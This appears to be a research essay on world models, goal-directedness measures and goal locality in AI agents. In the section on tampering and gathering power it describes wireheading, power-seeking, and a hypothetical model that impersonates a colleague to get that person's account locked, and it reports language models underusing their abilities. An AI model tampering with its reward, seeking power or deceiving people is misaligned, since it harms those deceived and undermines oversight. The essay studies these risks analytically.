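Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's Good Regulator theorem (1970) is much weaker than the title of their paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, as Richens, Abel and colleagues explain in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Conant and Ashby proved that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment always responds to the same state with the same action. They interpret this fixed mapping from states to actions as a model. But the regulator may take the same action in every state, so a heater that is permanently on could count as having a model.

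*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, an earlier post by Wentworth, gives a condition under which the best regulator with no unnecessary parts builds a model inside itself. The condition relies on an information bottleneck. For example, suppose someone studies a month of weather records, can keep only one page of notes, and learns afterwards whether to plan a picnic, a sailing trip or a kite festival. One page can't hold a separate plan for every possible event, so the most useful notes describe the weather. The page is then a part of the system that we could find and read.

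Control theorists have a similar result, the internal model principle. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explainer written on a Dovetail fellowship, gives the usual wording, which is that a feedback regulator must incorporate "a dynamic model of its environment in its internal structure".

Suppose a heated room steadily loses one kilowatt of heat, and its controller supplies half a kilowatt for each degree below the target. The room settles two degrees too cold, because the heater would switch off at the target temperature. To hold the target exactly, the controller must supply one kilowatt while its thermometer shows no error, so the required output has to come from the controller's memory. If the heat loss rises and falls over the day, something in the controller has to follow the same cycle.

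*Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II*, a later explainer, presents a general theorem by Cai and Wonham whose three conditions are feedback, regulation and observability. A reader of the first explainer objected that such a theorem seems to assume its conclusion. That explainer's author replied that this "sounds about right", and that Wonham and colleagues add the claim that working controllers naturally meet the assumptions. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues that the principle and the Good Regulator theorem both define "internal model" so broadly that systems without one count as having one. Thobani thinks a model must at least make predictions that represent variables in the target system.

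The principle gives a reason to expect the room's controller to contain a copy of the daily cycle, which a table of responses need not contain. But the controller has only one target and never compares plans, so the principle doesn't support the half of the conjecture about search.

### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent can pursue a wide enough range of goals, its choices reveal how its environment works. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always sees the current one, and that an action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). They also assume that the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. They treat the agent as a fixed rule that takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action, and they assume nothing about its training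 or architecture.

A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, each to be met now, at the next step or eventually. It can also be a choice between such sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of δ for goals up to depth n if its probability of achieving each one is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

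The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] )

For P = 0.7, this gives:

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 201 reveals as much as a perfect agent at depth 21. Rare events are an exception. The absolute error in their estimated probability is small, but it can be large relative to the probability itself, so an imperfect agent may not need to know about them at all.

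The proof contains a procedure for extracting the probabilities from an agent's behaviour. Suppose a caterer answers the phone with probability 0.7, and we want to recover this number. We give the agent the goal of either raising its left hand and then having at most k of its next ten calls answered, or raising its right hand and then having more than k answered. With k = 6, the chance of success is 35% for the left hand and 65% for the right. With k = 7, it is 62% for the left and 38% for the right. A perfect agent therefore switches from right to left at k = 7, and dividing by ten gives 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch anywhere from 6 to 8. We only need to see which hand the agent raises, so it never has to make the calls. Raising the hand counts as one subgoal and each call counts as two (placing it and getting the result), so the goal has depth 21.

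Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience and queried them with goals of increasing depth. The recovered model's average error was 0.171 with the least experience and goals of depth 10, and 0.031 with the most experience and depths of 200 or more. The procedure worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from choices alone. It doesn't test whether agents built without a model acquire one, because each agent had an explicit world model and planned with it.

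By contrast, if an agent cares only about the next state, its choices place no limits on any single transition probability, even if it always chooses perfectly. If it presses the left button to ring a bell, we learn only that the right button is no more likely to ring it. Pressing the left button would be a perfect choice whether both buttons always work or neither ever does.

### Goal depth and distance

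This contrast seems to support Wentworth, since a world model becomes necessary only when goals reach beyond the next step. Goal depth resembles distance because the first action affects success only through a series of later events. But depth is the number of events the goal mentions, while distance is the number of layers of the world between that action and the outcome.

The goal "eventually reach the far side of the maze" has a depth of one, however many steps it takes. The theorem implies nothing about goals of this kind because its bound is infinite at n = 1, and the result for agents that look one step ahead doesn't cover them either. Such goals don't require a world model. If every state can be reached from every other, an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach any given state with probability 1. The theorem sets no deadline, so this counts as achieving the goal, even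 though it would take too long for the party planner.

The theorem also assumes an agent that accepts many goals, though the proof uses only a small set of them. Wentworth's premise mentions only one target. A system that fills the same room on the 30th of every month may be very robust and still not respond to any other goal, so the extraction procedure couldn't start.

An earlier theorem, proved by Richens and Everitt in 2024, is closer to the requirement of robustness. They showed that agents that keep performing well when their environment changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment. If two things always occur together, an agent can plan without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know once somebody interferes with one of them.

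### Random agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The first extension covers agents that choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent could otherwise toss a coin to decide which hand to raise. Exactly one of the two alternatives will come true, so the coin gives the agent at least half of the best possible chance of success, even if it knows nothing about the caterer.

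The second extension covers environments whose state the agent can't fully observe, as Wentworth requires of any solution. The theorem holds even if all states look the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that, after the first action, the agent can do no better on these particular goals than move at random, since it will eventually reach the right place, possibly without noticing, and there is no penalty for delay. The only skill it needs is judging which alternative is more likely.

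This matters for the conjecture because the proof depends on goals that involve almost no steering. In the example, the agent can't make the caterer answer more often and only has to bet correctly on how often the caterer will, so its bets reveal the probability. Cifuentes also notes that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes rather than to the actual state, and that it might fail if delays were penalized. Both conditions hold in most real steering.

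Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The goal about ten calls combines all 1,024 possible sequences of answered and unanswered calls. Each of his goals offers only two sequences, such as three answered calls in a row or one unanswered call. If the caterer answers with probability 0.7, a perfect agent prefers the three answered calls (34% against 30%). If the first option is four answered calls instead, the agent prefers the one unanswered call (30% against 24%). These two choices show that the probability is between 0.68 and 0.73. For agents that don't randomise, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

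### A recoverable model is not yet a module

The term "world model" is broad. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing one. The theorem's agents have a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning.

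They argue that in a neural network the information must also be present in the internal activity, because that activity determines the policy. This is right, but it doesn't follow that the information sits in one place, behind a Markov blanket, where a search process can query it. It could be spread over the whole network, or mixed up with the choice of actions as in Flint's planner.

Suppose we extend the second planner's table to cover every goal as well as every history. Whoever fills it in correctly must know the caterer's habits, and the extraction procedure will recover those habits from the planner's choices. It will recover the same numbers from the first planner, who thinks about the caterer and compares plans, because its only input is which hand each planner raises.

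## Finding and scoring steering in trained systems

Suppose a language model plans the party. It can send emails, read the replies and book a caterer. An analyst who wants to know whether it steers the party, and by how many bits, has to supply four things:

- a causal graph with layers between the model's outputs and the party
- a boundary, which could enclose the trained network alone, the network together with the software that sends its emails, or even the process that trained it
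- a target, such as the number of guests in the living room on the 30th
- a reference distribution for what would have happened without the model

A trained network is a long list of numbers, and nobody can identify any of the four just by inspecting it. Several methods infer part of this from experiments, but each requires assuming the rest.

### Changing how the world responds

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) start from the idea that agents act for reasons. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't change if the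 pipe were wider.

Their worked example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. Its causal graph is

D → X → U

where D is the mouse's choice of left or right, X is the square it ends up on, and U is whether it gets the cheese. The mouse goes where it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

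pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

Each variable also gets a mechanism, which specifies how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is p, the mechanism of U is q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. The test changes one mechanism at a time, gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and checks whether its policy changes too:

| p | q | Chance of cheese if right | Chance of cheese if left | Best choice |
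|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |

A mouse that wants cheese responds to both p and q. The experimenter cuts links in the graph to find out which variable the mouse cares about for its own sake. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to p, so its position was only a means. If the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, the mouse stops responding to q as well, so it was adapting for the sake of its choice's consequences. The procedure therefore labels D as a decision and U as what the decision is for. In the terms used here, D is part of the boundary and U is the target.

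Cutting links helps us study steering at a distance because it separates the target from the layers before it. Suppose the language model learns that the number of acceptances has no bearing on how many guests turn up. If it keeps rewriting its invitations to win acceptances, they are its target, and if it stops, they were only a means. But the answer depends on which variables the analyst included. As Kenton and colleagues point out, if the real target is missing from the graph, the procedure labels the variables just before it as the target. An analyst who leaves out the party will conclude that acceptances are the target. The test can't rule out a target beyond the graph.

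Whether something counts as an agent also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, so by this definition it isn't an agent. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known how the heater would behave. Kenton and colleagues treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes.

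A language model is harder to classify. Its weights are fixed too, but if someone tells it in the prompt that the email server is down and it phones the guests instead, it has adapted without retraining. In an introductory post from the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues also count what a model learns from its prompt as adaptation. They suggest grading adaptation by how fast it happens, how well it works, and the range of changes to the world and to the goal that a system can cope with. The range of changes to the world corresponds to robustness in Wentworth's definition.

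Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. Two are especially demanding. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way, and the agents must always respond optimally. No experimenter has that much control over the surroundings of a model that emails real people, though they might come close in a simulated world. Another assumption is that separate agents have separate goals. When a human and a robot share a goal, the procedure merges them into a single agent.

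### How well a goal predicts choices

The adaptation test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure, in which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming it has that goal helps to predict its choices.

To calculate this, they take a utility function U and construct model policies that achieve various levels of expected utility but are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision d after an observation s, these policies have the form

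P_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / ∑ exp(β E[U | d′, s])

where the sum runs over all available options d′. If β is 0, the model chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is the advantage of the best-fitting model over random guessing:

score = max over β of E[log₂ P_β(d | s) − log₂(1 / number of options)]

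The average is over the system's actual behaviour, and the terms for successive decisions add together. The paper uses natural logarithms, which give the same score in different units.

Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes towards it 90% of the time. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The model that predicts the mouse best also goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, so the score is

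0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 1 = 0.531 bits

A mouse that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.278 bits, and one that always succeeds scores 1 bit. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this can add a minus sign to the scores of policies that do worse than chance.

The score measures something different from bits of optimisation, as a short calculation (not in the paper) shows. Let the result of the mouse's choice pass through noisy layers before it reaches the target, each of which reverses it with probability 0.1. For the bits of optimisation, take a mouse that chooses at random as the reference, so that the reference probability of cheese is always 1/2:

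| Noisy layers | Chance of cheese | Bits of optimisation at the target | Best-fitting β | Goal-directedness (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.531 | 1.10 | 0.531 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.320 | 1.37 | 0.531 |
| 5 | 0.631 | 0.050 | 3.35 | 0.531 |
| 10 | 0.543 | 0.005 | 10.2 | 0.531 |

One noisy layer reduces the expected utility of the better choice from 1 to 0.8 and raises that of the worse choice from −1 to −0.8. A larger β makes up for this, so the model predicts the mouse as well as before. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that multiplying a utility function by a nonzero constant never changes the score. The score drops to zero only if the choice has no effect on the target.

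This partly answers Shimi's worry about incompetent agents. A planner whose invitations nearly all go to spam may still score high on goal-directedness while applying almost no bits of steering to the party. Wentworth's definition requires the steering to succeed, so a high score isn't enough to meet it.

### Near and far targets

If a layer S separates a system's decisions from a target T, the score for T can't exceed the score for S. The proof uses the conversion behind Wentworth's old objection, which turns any goal about the target into an equivalent goal about the layer. As in that objection, the conversion works in only one direction. For example, a planner who always types with the left hand scores 1 bit if the target is which hand they use, and zero if the target is the party.

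MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we needn't look arbitrarily far ahead for evidence of goal-directedness, because an agent with a goal for next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow. To learn how far ahead a system's goals reach, though, we have to compare the scores at several layers. If the score for the party is almost as high as the score for the emails, a goal about the party explains the choices almost as well as any goal about the emails could.

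The score is useless at the nearest possible layer, the system's own actions, because every policy that never randomises gets the maximum there, just as a rock can be said to optimise whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model with respect to the text it outputs. Like Wentworth, they choose a target that leaves out the system's own actions.

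They tested the score in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. A program starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff squares between them. It gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else. With probability 0.3, the wind blows it one square further towards the cliff. They also let a small neural network search for whichever utility function predicted the program's moves best. The scores below are in natural units and cover many moves:

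| Program | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random moves | 0.008 | 0.091 |
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Random moves lower both scores, as expected. Enlarging the goal mostly lowers the score for the true reward, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of aiming at the goal. The second score stays high because the program always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal containing only those squares predicts its path better than the full goal does. When the goal was a single square, the search did slightly worse than the true reward function, which it should have been able to match.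 When the search is imperfect, the method guarantees only a lower bound.

The score takes a lot of computation in complex environments, and it covers only the situations the system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and then visit different parts of the grid. A high score is therefore no evidence of robustness. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining their score with interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues, but leave this to future work.

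### Whether language models use their abilities

A language model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

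Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. Random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.1 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 17.2 cm. The model gains 1.1 cm over random out of a possible 2.2 cm, so its score is 0.5. A model with weak abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

The blocks in the experiments were between 5 and 10 cm tall. The models could measure them as often as they liked, with a random error of about 10% each time. In the four main tasks, the models had to:

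- build the tallest two-block tower after measuring the blocks
- divide blocks of known height into two towers of nearly equal height
- actually build those two towers while the program replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia
- do all of this without knowing the heights in advance

Everitt and colleagues tested each model on the separate steps to estimate its abilities, then ran 10,000 simulations of how well a model with those abilities could do on the whole task. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks.

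Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The clearest failure was that every model took significantly fewer measurements of a block's height when finding the height was a step towards building something than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so. The drop was about the same whatever the larger task was, so there was no sign that effort kept falling as the final result got further away.

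Poor ability didn't explain the scores. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified set of towers, yet did no better than the other models when building was part of a larger task. A system prompt telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they were still far below what its abilities allowed.

The score relies on the separate steps revealing everything a model can do. If a model also performs below its ability on those steps, its estimated abilities will be too low and its goal-directedness score too high. The experiments also consider only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to finish quickly may be pursuing the goal of speed well when it measures a block only once. The researchers tested models from early 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often invented the program's replies, so the results provide little evidence about the systems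 in use now.

### Empowerment without a maximum

If nobody knows what a system is steering towards, one can at least measure its influence. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, do this with a quantity they call effective empowerment:

average over states s of I(action now; later state | s)

Klyubin's original measure, empowerment, takes the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, while this version uses the agent's own choices. The two can differ greatly. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. Its empowerment is 1 bit, but if it chooses all the actions equally often, the mutual information between its action and the resulting state is only about 0.08 bits.

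An agent that always does the same thing in the same state has an effective empowerment of zero, however well it steers, because its action is completely predictable. If Song and colleagues had given each agent a single fixed goal, a perfect agent could have scored zero, but the goals in their games varied. For example, when a robot is sent to one of four rooms at random and always gets there, an observer who doesn't know its instructions learns its destination from its first move, gaining 2 bits of information. The score therefore reflects how reliably an agent reaches many different goals, which is close to what Flint calls retargetability.

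Counting states doesn't work well for text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state. Song and colleagues therefore train a network to convert texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts mean similar things. Their method then estimates how much knowing the action improves predictions of a later observation. They tested it in a 5-by-5 grid and in Tower of Hanoi (a puzzle about moving disks between rods), where they could also calculate the correct values directly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the correct values was 0.80 to 0.94. These tests used 800 runs with GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

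An agent shut in by fixed boxes had very low effective empowerment. An agent that could push the boxes aside had higher effective empowerment than an agent with an open path between fixed boxes. When the researchers added boxes or disks, effective empowerment fell relative to the theoretical maximum, and so did the agents' rewards. They also report that effective empowerment correlated strongly with average success in more realistic tests of web browsing and tool use. This supports using the measure as a sign of general ability. The measure may also reveal influence that a test with a fixed goal would miss, but it can't show which outcome an agent is steering towards.

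The measure also gives more weight to nearby effects. It draws the later state at random, and the probability of each delay is multiplied by γ for every additional step. If γ is 0.9, the average delay is 9 steps and only about 4% of the draws lie 30 or more steps ahead, so a planner's effect on an event 30 steps later would barely change the result.

### Looking inside

Behaviour alone can't distinguish a planner from a table of responses, so some researchers also examine the network's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a language model that moves through a grid towards a goal. The researchers compared the model's moves with optimal ones while varying the grid's size, the number of obstacles and the arrangement of goals. The model's performance depended on the difficulty of the task, but it coped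 with changes to the grid that left the difficulty the same.

They then trained probes, small programs that estimate particular facts from a network's activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans for several moves. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model reasoned in text, its activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move.

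This is the kind of evidence needed to test Wentworth's conjecture, because it concerns the inside of a system, but it falls short of showing a world model behind a Markov blanket. A probe can find information that the network never uses, and agreement between the map and the moves doesn't prove that one produces the other. Testing that would require altering the map and checking whether the model's moves change. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests based on interventions, which are meant to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores and stabilises them.

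### The objection that every score depends on a frame

All these methods leave some choices to the analyst:

| Method | What the analyst chooses | What the method works out |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | the variables and their mechanisms | the arrows, the decisions and the target |
| MacDermott and colleagues | the decisions, the target variables and random choice as the reference | the degree of goal-directedness and, if unknown, the utility function |
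| Everitt and colleagues | the model, the goal in the prompt and random play as the reference | the share of its abilities that the model uses |
| Song and colleagues | the agent, its goals during the test and how far ahead to look | its influence on later states |

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that such choices are unavoidable. It calls them a reference frame and claims that each of its four conditions for agency depends on one.

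It illustrates the choice of an agent's boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where we can count the stick as part of the person or part of the world. Similarly, we could draw a learning program's boundary around a whole neural network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. Even the program's optimal policy can depend on where we draw the boundary.

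The second condition is that a system is the source of its own actions. A wall knocked over by a wrecking ball doesn't meet this condition, because the push came from outside. Kenton and colleagues' test can tell such cases apart, but whether it finds an agent may depend on which plausible set of variables we choose.

Goals depend on a frame because a utility function that is zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Likewise, we can credit a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees with the goal of doing so. To rule out such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help prediction.

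The last condition is adaptation. A fixed rule that maps inputs to actions can be called adaptive because it responds differently to different inputs, or non-adaptive because it always responds the same way to the same input.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It argues that looking inside a system doesn't avoid the problem, since researchers still have to decide what to count as a goal. The probes in the grid study, for instance, found the goal's location because the researchers already knew what the goal was. The paper recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

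I think the objection is right that every score depends on a frame, but this doesn't make all frames equally good. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* offers a philosophical argument rather than a proof, and leaves open how to choose a frame. Some of its examples are also less convincing once we state a principle for choosing one. For instance, a utility function that is zero everywhere predicts behavior no better than chance, so MacDermott and colleagues' method gives it a score of zero.

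A goal-directedness score depends on the frame, as speed does, but it can still be useful if the analyst fixes the frame before seeing the results and uses the same one for every system in the comparison. The analyst should also have a reason for choosing the frame that doesn't depend on the score. For example, if we want to know whether a model is influencing people's political opinions, the graph should include those opinions whether or not they make the model look like an agent.

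No rule converts an agency score exactly from one frame to another, as physics does for speed, but a few results limit how much a score can change. Rescaling the utility function leaves MacDermott and colleagues' score unchanged, and moving the target behind another layer can't raise it. For a given reference distribution, bits of optimisation can't rise with distance either. Where there is no theorem, we can check whether the conclusion holds in several frames. Everitt and colleagues found roughly the same ranking of models in all four of their tasks, though every task involved stacking blocks.

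A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. Suppose the language model that plans the party is also collecting the guests' addresses for some later use, and the analyst's graph contains only the party. The model may score poorly because some of its emails don't increase attendance. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, finding no evidence of a goal in the chosen variables doesn't mean the system has no goal.

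## How far away a goal lies and which risks follow

Even if an analyst establishes that the language model planning the party steers something, the danger still depends on its target. If the model's goal is for a spreadsheet cell to show 30 guests, it can type 30 into the cell, but if its goal is for 30 people to stand in the living room, money and access to the guests' calendars help.

Shimi (2020), in *Locality of goals*, orders goals by how far from a system one has to look to check whether it has achieved them. The goal "my sensor reads 23" is about as local as a goal can be. "Keep this room at 23 °C" is less local, and "nobody in the world dies of cancer" is much less local still. To define the idea, Shimi takes a model of the world that includes the system and draws the smallest ball around the system that contains everything needed to check the goal. If the ball has radius r,

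locality ∝ 1 / r

The model could be a causal graph. If the model includes time, the radius also covers how far into the past and future one has to look. A robot's goal may be to twitch as much as possible over the next second, over the next two seconds or for the rest of time, and the goal becomes less local as the period gets longer.

Shimi distinguishes this short-sightedness from whether a goal ever ends. The wish for an ice cream ends once the person has eaten one. The wish never to be more than four hours away from eating an ice cream lasts forever, but Shimi still calls it short-sighted, since a window of eight hours is enough to check it at any moment. This works only if we check each moment separately, because checking the goal for all moments at once would take forever.

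### The thermostat and four places for a goal

Part of the idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *The Intentional Stance*, he is willing to attribute beliefs and desires even to a thermostat. One could say that it wants the room to be warmer and believes that the boiler is off. But Dennett thinks this description credits the thermostat with too much, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism, connected to other devices, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

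Shimi concludes that the thermostat's goal is about its sensor, and that the room matters only because somebody mounted the sensor there. If a guest holds a hand-warmer against the sensor, the heating goes off and the room gets cold, but the goal is still met because the sensor shows the right number.

Now suppose an engineer adds a camera, position data and the ability to infer the room's temperature from them together. The more the engineer adds, the fewer other jobs the device could do without internal changes. Eventually only one interpretation of its internal states works in practice, and Dennett would then say the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

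Shimi's other starting point is a classification by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Given a Cartesian boundary, a goal can depend on:

- the environment, as most human goals do
- the system's input, as with the thermostat
- the system's output, as with a robot that simply twitches and doesn't even try to keep twitching
- the system's internals, as with a very depressed person who wants only to feel good

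Many goals depend on several of these at once.

### Tampering and gathering power

Shimi connects locality to two kinds of danger. If a system's goal concerns its own input, the system can achieve it by tampering with its sensors or its reward, which researchers call wireheading, or by exploiting loopholes in how its designers specified the goal. If the goal concerns something far away in the environment, a false reading doesn't achieve it. But the system has reason to acquire money, computers or influence, which help with many distant goals, and it may destroy things people value that aren't part of its goal.

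The two dangers can also occur together. Suppose the model's goal is for the spreadsheet cell to show 30 tonight, but a colleague in another country checks the cell every hour and corrects it. The model could phone the company's help desk, pretend to be the colleague and have the colleague's account locked. The goal is very local, because it can be checked by looking at one computer tonight, but the model would be deceiving people thousands of kilometres away to achieve it.

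So a system with a local goal may still act far away to achieve it. A sufficiently capable system with a sensor goal may have as much reason to gather power as one whose goal is to change the world, if somebody might interfere with the sensor. Shimi's claim is therefore best read as applying to systems that can achieve their local goals with little effort. Any method meant to make a system safe by keeping its goals local has to address the example of the locked account.

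### Objections to the radius

A comment under Shimi's post raises several difficulties with measuring locality, including whose view of the world determines the radius. Suppose we can tell from a memory chip 30 centimetres away that a system has achieved its goal, but the system itself has to check another chip 200 miles away. The commenter argues that 200 miles is the relevant distance for safety, because the system will exert influence that far.

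The radius also depends on the state of the world. "Keep this room above 23 degrees" is a local goal until someone moves the room to the other side of the continent, or splits it into pieces and takes them to different galaxies. In the worst case, nearly any goal about the environment has an unlimited radius. Conversely, even a goal about the whole world becomes local if the system places a small part of itself next to everything it needs to check. The commenter suspected that, with rules to exclude such tricks, the radius would take only two values, about zero for environmental goals and about one for all others.

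Uncertainty causes a similar problem. Someone who wants to be certain they have eaten an ice cream could search all of the universe that light allows them to reach and still not rule out that a clever magician had deceived them. The commenter therefore suggests measuring the distance a system must look to be sure with some probability p. That distance depends heavily on p. A party planner content with 95% certainty counts the guests once, while one who wants 99.9999% may install cameras and have them guarded.

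A single number also mixes up distance and size. A system that cares about one vase on the far side of the galaxy gets the same locality as one that cares about the entire galaxy. The commenter proposes covering the relevant places with balls of some minimum size k and adding up their radii. A single vase then scores 1/k and the galaxy scores far less. But a vase on the system's own table would also score 1/k, so this number no longer measures distance. It seems better to report both numbers. Shimi noted that distributed computing, from which he took the idea of locality, measures both how far in a network a computer must look to solve its part of a problem and how many other computers it must consult.

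The most fundamental objection is that environmental goals don't exist, because a system can check only its inputs, its outputs and its memory. People judge whether the room is full by what they see and remember, so on this view they are just complicated thermostats with internal states.

A system can check whether it has met a goal only through its inputs, but it doesn't follow that all goals are about inputs. Suppose two systems can each press a button that freezes the thermometer at 23. Both have to decide using inputs and memory, but a system that evaluates the predicted reading will press the button, and one that evaluates the predicted temperature of the room will not. Kenton and colleagues' test can distinguish them by changing how the world responds and checking whether their behaviour changes. The objection is stronger against the claim that environmental goals prevent wireheading.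 As the commenter points out, people often deceive themselves without choosing to, and a system with a goal about the room must look for signs that its readings are false.

### The cognitive light cone

The biologist Michael Levin proposed a related measure in 2019. He characterises any agent, from a cell to a society, by how far its largest goals can extend in space and time. He calls this boundary a cognitive light cone, after the region of space and time that a light signal can reach. The cone of a bacterium following sugar covers only its immediate surroundings and the next few moments. A dog's is larger but doesn't include what happens in a distant town next year. A person can work for something on the other side of the world that will happen after their own death.

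Shimi's measure applies to a single goal, while Levin's applies to the agent. A person who wants an ice cream has a very local goal but a huge light cone. We need both measures to assess safety. The model with the spreadsheet cell, for example, has a local goal, but its ability to plan around a colleague abroad makes that goal dangerous.

Levin also uses the cone to explain how small agents combine into larger ones. Cells connected electrically and chemically can jointly pursue larger goals, such as growing an organ to the right shape. He interprets cancer as the reverse, in which cells lose this connection and return to the small goals of a single cell, treating the rest of the body as environment. The group of friends in Wentworth's *Distributed Decisions* is a similar case, except that it forms for one evening. The vase problem remains, because a cone large enough to contain one distant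 thing also contains everything nearer.

### Why distant goals might share subgoals

The claim that distant goals lead systems to gather power relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that many final goals give reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. In a comment on *Locality of goals*, Wentworth suggested that this follows from his work on summaries.

Draw a Markov blanket around some part of the world X. Anything outside it depends on X only through a summary f(X). Let a goal u concern something outside the blanket, Y. If we set X to a state x by intervening, the goal's expected value depends only on the summary of x:

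E[u(Y) | do(X = x)] = v(f(x))

The function v differs from goal to goal, but f is the same for all of them. For example, let X be the complete physical state of the computers that store a bank account. The rest of the world responds to the balance, not to the exact pattern of magnetisation on a disk. The balance is therefore all that matters about this account to a party planner, a cancer charity or a paperclip manufacturer.

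The argument gives a reason for distant agents to care about the same *variable*, but not for them to want the same *value*. Suppose two flatmates share a heater that affects everything outside it only through the heat it gives off. If one wants the flat at 18 degrees and the other at 23, both want control of the heater but would set it differently.

Money is different because a larger balance usually allows everything that a smaller one does. If S(m) is the set of outcomes that someone with balance m can choose from, the best outcome available to them has the value

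v(m) = max u(y) over all y in S(m)

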